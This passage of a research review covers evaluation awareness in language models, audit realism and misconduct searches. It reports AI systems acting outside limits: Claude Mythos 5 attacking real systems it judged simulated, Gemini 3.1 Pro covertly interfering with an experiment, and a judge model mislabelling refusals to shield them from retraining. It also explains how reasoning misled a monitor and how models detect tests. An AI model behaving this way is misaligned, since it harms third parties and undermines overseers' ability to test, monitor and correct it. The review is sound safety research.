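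|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.569 | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.717 | 0.406 |

With the original replies, the Claude conversations looked more real than the GPT-5.4 ones. With the judges' replies, the requests to Claude looked more like tests than the requests to GPT-5.4 did. The style of the original replies had therefore affected the judgments more than the requests had. A person deciding whether a request was genuine would presumably look mainly at the request.

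### One ability or sensitivity to format?

A model could do well on such a test by recognising the layout of a benchmark question. Brackets and placeholder names, for example, provided much of the signal in the small models Singh and Chaudhary studied.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters to find out how much format matters. On ordinary transcripts, 24 models did better than chance at telling tests from real use. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier work by Joe Needham and colleagues. Model size made little difference, but post-training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17.

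They then used 5,733 prompts in which format and context varied separately. Some prompts with a test context read like casual requests, and some with a real-use context were laid out like a benchmark. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, about the level of guessing. When a prompt had a benchmark layout, these two models nearly always labelled it a test, whatever its context.

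Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across the models. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures, the only statistically significant one showed that models better at recognising tests changed their behaviour less when the researchers framed a harmful request in different ways (−0.79). A model's ability to recognise tests in ordinary transcripts did not predict its performance once format was controlled (−0.18). With about 35 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.33 in either direction to be significant, so weaker links may exist, but a single common ability should have produced strong ones.

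These are small models, and the result may not hold for the leading ones. EvalDetectBench did not vary format and context separately, so its scores don't show how much of the leading models' success comes from format.

### Comparing activations with what models write

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probe is a direction in the space of activations:

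direction = average activations for "real user" − average activations for "AI evaluator"

A new prompt's score is the position of its activations along this direction. Suppose a layer's two activations average (4, 3) for real users and (1, 3) for evaluators. The direction is (3, 0), so only the first activation affects the score. A prompt with activations of (1.5, 9) scores near the evaluator end, even though its second activation is far from anything in the original pairs.

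In six open-weight models, the probe separated real users' messages from the questions of an honesty benchmark. Its AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, though it fell below 0.5 at some layers. The two sets also differed in format and subject, so the probe may have detected those differences too.

The probe's scores were a poor guide to whether the models would mention a test. When the models answered 1,000 questions from the benchmark three times each, at least 93.9% of every model's responses showed no sign of awareness, which would make any prediction difficult. The correlation between a question's score and whether the response mentioned a test stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models a random direction predicted mentions at least as well. However, the probe's direction can influence what a model writes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations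 towards the evaluator end, the models they steered mentioned tests more often.

A model's answers to direct questions can also fail to reflect information in its activations. When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of prompts, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at telling tests from real use fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on activations for the original wording still separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Poor accuracy on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has no internal signal of the difference.

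### How often is awareness unspoken?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in words, offer another way to look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model check the NLA's descriptions of the activations at those tokens. If any description referred to a test, they counted the model as aware in that transcript.

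They used 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. On ten of the 16, the check flagged more than 5% of transcripts as aware. On seven of those ten, the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test. For comparison, they ran the check on 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two (4%), and in both the user was designing evaluations.

In one alignment test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its reasoning showed no suspicion. But an NLA description of its activations called the situation a constructed scenario designed to manipulate it.

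The percentages depend on the counting rule. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, independently each time, checking 50 tokens would flag about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of transcripts that contained no awareness. The rule can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of spoken awareness, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

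In one such comparison, Claude rewrote test questions to sound like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Across 11 tests, the rewritten versions produced the same amount of unspoken awareness of being tested as the originals, or less, although several of the differences were too small to be reliable.

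### Making audits more realistic

Many alignment tests now use simulation. In Petri, an open-source tool, one model acts as the auditor. It follows a short written scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results when the model under test reads a file or runs a command. The auditor can reveal that the scenario is simulated, for instance by making the user behave implausibly or by inventing tool results that contradict each other.

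Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. The developers also rewrote the scenarios to add specific names and places and make opportunities for misconduct less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced spoken awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the new scenarios alone by 21.7%.

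Some cues are harder to remove because the test needs them. A scenario that offers a model unusual authority or secret information may look suspicious for that reason alone. Anthropic calls such cues task-driven and distinguishes them from environment-driven cues, such as inconsistent tool results.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to improve the environment. They gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model), real tool definitions and real code. They measured the effect by showing a judge one audit transcript and one real transcript at a time and asking which was real:

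realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit as real ÷ all pairs

In five scenarios, the auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix code without changing the tests, one of which no correct code could pass. With Sonnet 4.5 also as the judge, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell audits from real use. The judge also complained much less often that an audit looked "too clean". Most people would see tidy code and clear instructions as signs of a well-run project.

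In a more dramatic scenario, where a model could prevent its own shutdown, adding real resources left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to only 19.3%. The remaining cues presumably came from the task itself.

Models can also mistake real conversations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues gave the judge pairs in which both transcripts were real, it tended to pick harmful requests as the test and ordinary coding sessions as the real conversation. When it rated transcripts one at a time, it also confidently classified some real coding sessions as tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less bias against harmful requests, so this bias varies between models. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded to real harmful requests, their reasoning mentioned a test about 1% of the time.

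### Does the order of the transcripts matter?

The realism win rate is sensitive to the order in which judges see the transcripts. In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon showed judges ten audits and ten real conversations in pairs, and varied which transcript came first. Judges were more likely to pick the audit as real when it came second. Position changed the average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first, and as genuine research when it came second.

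Menon also asked the judges to rate each transcript on its own, from 0 for synthetic to 10 for real. No audit had a higher average rating than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. In the paired comparisons, with the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit as real in 28% to 45% of pairs, and Opus 4.5 picked it in 4.4% to 7%.

This makes the 32.8% figure doubtful as an absolute measure of realism, since it came from Sonnet 4.5. In a small trial with audits that used real resources, Opus 4.5 never mistook an audit for a real conversation. The improvement from 4.6% is more credible because the same kind of judge assessed the audits before and after the change, and the individual ratings and the rate of spoken awareness also improved. It is less clear which form of comparison best reflects what a model does during a real task, when it sees only one situation and nobody has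 asked whether it is real.

### Does lower awareness bring worse behaviour?

If models behave well only because they suspect a test, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour. The evidence so far is mixed:

- Adding real resources did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the realistic versions, but the uncertainty was large.
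- Most models in the Petri 2.0 comparison misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they missed the opportunities for misconduct once these were less obvious.
- In tests by Nayan and colleagues, telling 35 open-weight models that a situation was real reduced the share of harmful requests they complied with from 18.0% to 12.2%. Telling them that someone would grade the answer reduced it to 13.2%. For one mid-sized model, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points.
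- Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards "deployment" made attempts to obtain harmful answers less successful, and steering it towards "evaluation" made them more successful. Each changed the success rate by about 7.5 points.

A test can suggest to a model that someone is watching, which might make it more careful. It can also suggest that the consequences are imaginary, which might make it less careful. A statement about grading emphasises that someone is watching, while the word "hypothetical" emphasises that the consequences are imaginary. This would explain why two cues that both point to a test can have opposite effects on behaviour.

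As the Petri result shows, making a scenario subtler changes what a model notices as well as how real the scenario seems, so a drop in misbehaviour may only mean that the model never noticed the opportunity to misbehave. There is no general rule for correcting a test score for evaluation awareness, because even the direction of the effect varies with the model and the cue.

### Why Claude Mythos 5 took 2026 for a simulation

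A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach the real internet.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, at first noticed the signs. It reasoned that if this was the real internet, the step it was considering would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that it was still in a simulation because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) and because the systems gave the year as 2026.

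The certificate authorities were genuine and the year was 2026, details a person would have found too ordinary to mention. The model's training data presumably ended before the exercise took place, so current dates would have been rare or absent in it. In later simulated tests of this kind of reasoning, a model produced the argument that the real year was 2025, so certificates dated 2026 must be fake. Any model used after its training data ends will encounter current dates, so they cannot be used to distinguish a test from real use.

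When security companies' automated scanners reacted to what the model had done, it also took them for a scripted part of the exercise. To a person, these unexpected scans would suggest that the system was connected to the outside world.

### The July account and the September assessment

In July, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to a false belief. Claude had been told that there was no internet access, so it treated what it found as part of the exercise. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

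In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew part of this explanation. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. The assessment found recklessness in Mythos 5, as well as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing.

The main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, to fresh instances of Mythos 5 that had no record of it. Asked whether each output came from a real or a simulated system, the fresh instances labelled 79% as real. In its reasoning during the incident, the original instance had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It had described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and had not considered the question in 27%.

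The comparison is not entirely even, because the fresh instances had to answer a direct question while the original was busy with a task. The original had also read a prompt that described the environment as a simulation, which deserved some weight. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure it is in a simulation, and each output is four times as likely to appear in a real system as in a simulation. After one output, the model should still be about 96% sure of a simulation. After five independent outputs, the odds are 4⁵ (1,024) to 99 that the system is real, so the model should be about 91% sure that it is. The prompt can therefore justify reading the first few outputs as simulated, but not keeping that conclusion through more than 1,800 actions.

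The model acknowledged possible real effects less often as evidence for a real system continued to accumulate. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By about action 250, about 15% did.

An unreleased research model in another of the incidents made a similar mistake but considered more seriously whether the system was real. It ran tests, and some of the results, such as implausibly fast replies, did suggest a simulation. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a fresh instance classed 66% of the same evidence that way. Whenever Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it admitted at least some bias.

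### Did the model believe what it wrote?

Anthropic next changed the evidence to test whether the model's statements explained its actions. When details near the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan were more realistic, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, whatever the details suggested. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

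Disbelief in the evidence was probably not the model's main reason for continuing, because changing what it wrote about the evidence changed its behaviour less than expected. Momentum seems to have played a part, since a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. When it admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took that back 56% of the time. These contradictory answers cannot all accurately report a single belief.

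The model's activations provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" were slightly more prominent in them when the model wrote that the environment was simulated, at 11.6% of token positions compared with 8.2% in matched text. Of 234 actions at which the model referred to a simulation, 44 had an NLA description indicating that something was real. NLA descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats these results as only weakly suggestive. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

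The evidence therefore supports biased interpretation well, while a hidden belief that the system was real is only a possibility. In either case, the model may have said that a date or certificate looked wrong to justify continuing, rather than to report what its activations represented as unfamiliar. An evaluator who collects such remarks to learn what a model finds unusual could be collecting its justifications instead.

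The same caution applies when a model correctly identifies a simulation. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incident and ran each of several models 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. In all the harmful runs that Anthropic reviewed, the model, in its reasoning, correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. These runs alone cannot show whether a model would hold back in a real situation or mistake it for a fake one.

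A model's account of its situation can also mislead other models. A monitor that Anthropic tested for detecting dangerous behaviour in transcripts flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

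## How can evaluators search for inputs that only people or only models find unusual?

Testers can look for these inputs by scoring how unusual each candidate is to people and, separately, to the model. Testers are most likely to misjudge the inputs with the largest gap between the two scores. Existing methods each do part of this.

### A procedure with two scores

1. Collect candidate inputs without picking the ones that look interesting, for example by sampling from real use.
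2. Ask people to rate how odd each input is, or measure how often they get it wrong.
3. Calculate a score for the model, such as rarity in its training data, perplexity, or the Mahalanobis distance of its activations.
4. Convert both scores to percentiles, so that 90 means more unusual than 90% of the candidates, and subtract the human score from the model's.
5. Run the model on inputs from both ends of the ranking and from the middle, and check whether its behaviour changes.

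The table applies the first four steps to five prompts from an imaginary pool of thousands. All the numbers are invented. Swahili speakers rate the Swahili prompt.

| Prompt | People | Rarity in training data | Gap | Activation distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an email dated after the training data ends | 5 | 90 | +85 | 35 | +30 |
| Answer a cooking question in Swahili | 10 | 60 | +50 | 98 | +88 |
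| Proofread a long shopping list that includes a cassowary | 90 | 95 | +5 | 20 | −70 |
| Continue the Declaration of Independence | 40 | 5 | −35 | 50 | +10 |
| Choose option A or B in a moral dilemma on a spaceship | 85 | 15 | −70 | 10 | −75 |

The email has the largest positive gap when measured by rarity, and people and the model seem to agree about the shopping list. The Swahili question ranks first when measured by activation distance, and the shopping list becomes a strong example of an input that only people find odd. Both rankings are valid because rarity and unusual processing are different senses of "new to the model". The spaceship dilemma ranks last in both, so a tester who wrote it to add variety probably added little.

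A large gap matters only if it affects what the model does. For the email, a tester could run the same text with an earlier date. If the model summarizes both versions equally well, the late date is harmless. If it concludes from the late date that the email must be part of a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the year 2026, the tester has found a problem that few people would have looked for.

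Selecting the inputs with the largest gaps between human and model percentiles also selects for measurement error. Suppose each percentile has a typical error of 10 points, so the gap has a typical error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points. Among 10,000 inputs with no real gap, the largest measured gap would usually be more than 50 points. Testers therefore need to score the selected inputs again with new raters.

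The easiest model score to obtain would be the model's own estimate of how well it will do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it, and every model overestimated its overall success rate. If a model overestimated by the same amount on every task, the percentiles would not change, but a model can also give a high estimate for an unfamiliar task.

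### Pictures that divide two models

Consulting people at every step of a search is slow. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, let two models disagree first and asked people afterwards. To find an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B as a 3, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise this score:

controversy = the smallest of *p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3) and 1 − *p*_B(7)

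Here *p*_A(7) is the probability model A gives that a 7 is present. If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7, the score is 0.80. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75. At least one model must be wrong about such an image, and evaluators don't need to know the right answer during the search.

They compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits, using 30 people's ratings of 820 images, and seven models that recognise CIFAR-10 objects, using 60 people's ratings. When both models in a pair had learned only to sort images into categories, the resulting images usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. This happened even with a network whose training had included pictures that were not digits. Models that had also learned what images in each category look like matched people better, but no model predicted a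 person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

The digit model that performed best overall was worse than the ordinary classifiers at predicting people's answers to ordinary digits, so testers who used only those digits would have ranked the models differently.

The number of searches grows quickly with the number of models and categories. Comparing every pair of nine models on every ordered pair of ten digits takes 3,240 searches (36 × 90). With 1,000 categories instead of ten, it would take about 36 million, so testers would have to run only a sample of them. The method also cannot find errors that both models share.

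### Sentences that models accept and people reject

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the idea to eight-word sentences. They asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with probabilities from nine language models. On random pairs of Reddit sentences, all the models matched people's choices about equally well, including one that used only counts of two-word sequences.

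The researchers found clear differences when they chose sentence pairs on which two models disagreed. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave a much higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

The researchers also wrote new sentences by computer. Starting from a natural sentence, *n*, they replaced one word at a time from a vocabulary of 29,157 to find a sentence, *s*, that solves this problem:

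minimise log *p*(*s*) under model A, while log *p*(*s*) ≥ log *p*(*n*) under model B

One search changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". This lowered the sentence's probability under GPT-2 but not under another model, ELECTRA. People who compared such sentences with the originals usually preferred the originals. On these pairs, every model that had rated the new sentence at least as probable as the original agreed with people less often than expected by chance. The search had therefore found text that was odd to people but not to a model, judging by the model's probabilities.

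The human part is cheap, at $5.95 per person, or about $600 for the 100 participants, but the method also needs access to the models' probabilities, which some companies do not provide. The study covers only short English sentences and models that are now old, so it provides little evidence about long conversations with current models.

### Out-of-context photographs

Testers can also search existing collections. Madras and Zemel found their photographs of cows on pavement by using labels that people had already attached. In general, their method is to choose some information about each picture, write a rule that uses it to pick out the pictures that are out of context, and test only on those.

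One rule uses the area that each thing covers. For an object *Y* and a possible context cue *C*, they calculated:

strength of cue = average of (area of *C* − area of *Y*) over pictures that contain *Y*

If cows cover 10% of the average cow picture and grass covers 40%, the strength of grass as a cue is 0.30, well above the cut-off of 0.05. A picture of a cow with none of its usual cues then counts as out of context, and so does a picture with a large area of grass but no cow. Another rule compares a picture's captions with the average caption for the object. The two rules can disagree, for example on a picture of the inside of an aeroplane, which is out of context by the area rule because no sky is visible.

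The choice of rule also affected which remedy did best. When the area rule defined the test, concentrating training on the group with the highest loss beat giving more weight to rare groups, but the two methods tied under the caption rule. On Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, concentrating on the highest-loss group raised the AUROC by 0.238 over ordinary training. This was more than five times the gain on Madras and Zemel's natural photographs, so artificial tests may overstate how well such remedies work.

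Once the labels exist, this search takes little work and can cover a whole collection. But it finds only cues that somebody has labelled, so it would miss a hidden pattern such as a copyright tag. Madras and Zemel accept that people will always have to find some exceptions by looking.

### Pictures that pretraining did not prepare a model for

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used a model's own activations to divide a test. They studied classifiers that start from CLIP, train further on a few kinds of picture, such as sketches and product photographs, and then face another kind. For each test picture, they measured how well CLIP had already matched it to its correct label before the further training:

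alignment score = cosine similarity between CLIP's activations for the picture and for its label in words

They discarded pictures that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and pictures that scored above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They then split the rest into two groups at a score of 0.21. The table gives the accuracy of CLIPood, one of the strongest methods, and of a model that had also trained on the kind of picture in the test. The camera-trap pictures come from the collection that Beery and colleagues used.

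| Test pictures | Classifier | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five collections | CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Average of five collections | Trained on the same kind of picture | 91.0% | 75.8% |
| Camera traps | CLIPood | 63.5% | 19.9% |
| Camera traps | Trained on the same kind of picture | 93.4% | 83.2% |

CLIPood's average fell by 27.6 points between the two halves, and the other model's fell by 15.2. Harder pictures and remaining labelling errors may therefore explain about half of CLIPood's drop, but they explain much less of its drop on the camera traps.

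Many of the poorly aligned pictures would seem ordinary to people, although nobody rated them. They included cars that were small beside historic buildings, and beds in photographs of whole children's rooms. Teterwak and colleagues also measured rarity, using how closely each picture resembled its nearest neighbour among 400 million training images. This predicted accuracy much less well than the alignment score did. A model can evidently be trained on similar pictures without learning to connect them with the right word.

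The score needs only one pass through CLIP per picture, but it also needs the correct label, so evaluators cannot use it to search unlabelled photographs. Teterwak and colleagues chose 0.21 as the cutoff because accuracy began to rise there, so the choice of cutoff accounts for some of the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

### Where people expect a model to succeed

People also have expectations about the model itself. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. Most random pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision.

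A small language model trained on the survey predicted whether people would change their estimate with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the earlier answer was right. The language model predicted more changes after wrong answers than after right ones.

Vafa and colleagues then used this small model to estimate people's confidence, *b*, that each of eight language models would answer a question correctly. They scored the estimates as follows, where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

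score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

A larger α penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. Each α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when they are at least α ÷ (1 + α) confident that it will answer correctly. This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table gives scaled averages for three of the models, and higher is better.

| Confidence required | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
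|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the lowest threshold and the worst at the highest. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but its right answers can make people trust it on questions it still gets wrong. For example, people who saw Llama 2 correctly identify David Hume's view of the basis of morality became more confident that it could tell which of two acts was clearly wrong, but it could not.

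The reversal appears in the table, but it is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in answers that were wrong. From the figures, that confidence works out to an average of about 62% for GPT-4's errors and 61% for Alpaca's, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The models are also old, and people's expectations may have changed with experience. Other evidence supports the general tendency. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans would also be hard for a language model.

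The survey cost more than $3,000 in payments, but a trained predictor can then score any number of questions. An evaluator could use the predictor to look for questions that people would trust the model to answer but that it gets wrong. However, the predictor estimates people's surprise at a failure, not whether the question itself looks odd to them.

### Searching the training data

Rarity is the easiest model score to define, and an index makes it practical to measure. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes indexes that cover 5 trillion tokens. Such an index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. A search can discard half of the remaining list at each step, so searching 5 trillion positions takes about 43 steps. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. But at 7 bytes per token, indexing all 5 trillion tokens takes about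 35 terabytes of storage.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one computer and checked whether test questions already appeared online. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculated the share of pieces that occurred in the web text. Contamination reached 40% in SQuAD, a reading test. Without such an index, a tester might easily mistake a question that is familiar to a model for a new one.

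In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used a family of models whose developers publish all their training data. They matched the models' answers against 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training, which took 4.46 seconds per answer on average. They warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

Exact matching misses reworded text. *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that infini-gram's counts change with capital letters and leading spaces. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, each new name broke up the match, and the true source of longer passages no longer ranked first. Most long prompts, even routine ones, have a count of zero anyway.

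Even a perfect count would measure only rarity, not the other two senses of "new to the model". Many developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders have to search public web pages instead. Researchers who train their own model can leave chosen material out of the training data, as Feng and colleagues did for MOOD.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

Some inputs may matter because they trigger a behaviour that testers would almost never see. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* asks how to estimate the probability of such a behaviour:

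probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1, for an input *x* from a distribution *D*

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's output, and *C* is 1 if the output shows the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on one in a billion inputs, a tester who tries 65,536 random inputs has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it.

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution, *q*, in which the behaviour is more common. To correct for the change, it weights each input that triggers the behaviour by *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*), where *p* is the original distribution. Suppose 10% of the inputs drawn from *q* trigger the behaviour, and each of these is a million times less probable under *p* than under *q*. The estimated probability of the behaviour under *p* is then 0.1 × 0.000001, or one in ten million. The model's gradients help to choose *q*, so evaluators don't have to guess what a triggering input looks like.

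Sometimes no practical search can find the input that triggers a behaviour, for instance if the trigger works like a secret code. Activation extrapolation estimates how likely the behaviour is without searching for a trigger. ARC's main version records the final activations for many inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the behaviour. The method relies on the two parts varying independently. It can also indicate a danger without identifying any input that causes it.

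ARC compared the methods on behaviours with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing computation equal to about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But the models had only one, two or four layers, and each behaviour was the choice of a single token. ARC also drew each input token independently, which produced strings such as unrelated English words. People would find nearly all of these inputs bizarre. The method ignores any input to which *D* gives no probability, so *D* would have to include realistic conversations for the method to cover them.

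### Searching for misconduct

Testers can also search directly for bad behaviour, without either novelty score. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic. They thought of situations in which misconduct would do harm, wrote them as simulated deployments, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts. They refined the scenarios against particular models until they found clear failures, then ran each scenario 20 times per model.

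In one scenario, an AI agent at a laboratory has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and ten other models never hid any in 200 runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these figures as rates in real use or as a ranking of models. They were searching for failures, and they developed this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate might fail just as often in a version that nobody tried. The rates are also uncertain because the samples are small. By the researchers' method, the 95% interval is 34% to 74% for 11 cases in 20 runs, and 0% to 16% for none in 20.

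The search covers long, complicated behaviour that the other methods cannot reach, but people must invent the scenarios and read the transcripts, so it starts from what they consider plausible and dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned a possible test in 12 of the 20 runs. Making simulations more realistic can reduce the cues that suggest a test, but may not remove them all.

Evaluators can learn more by changing one detail of a scenario than by inventing a new scenario. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When told that developers would instead train against whatever received the "compliant" label, it gave the wrong label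 in only 3.3% of cases on the same transcripts.

Most people would consider how a label will be used irrelevant to whether it is correct. Judges from other companies were wrong much less often, in 1.1% to 14.4% of cases with the original wording. However, the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Automated searches rely on judges like these to choose which transcripts a person reads, so they can miss misconduct that the judge approves of.
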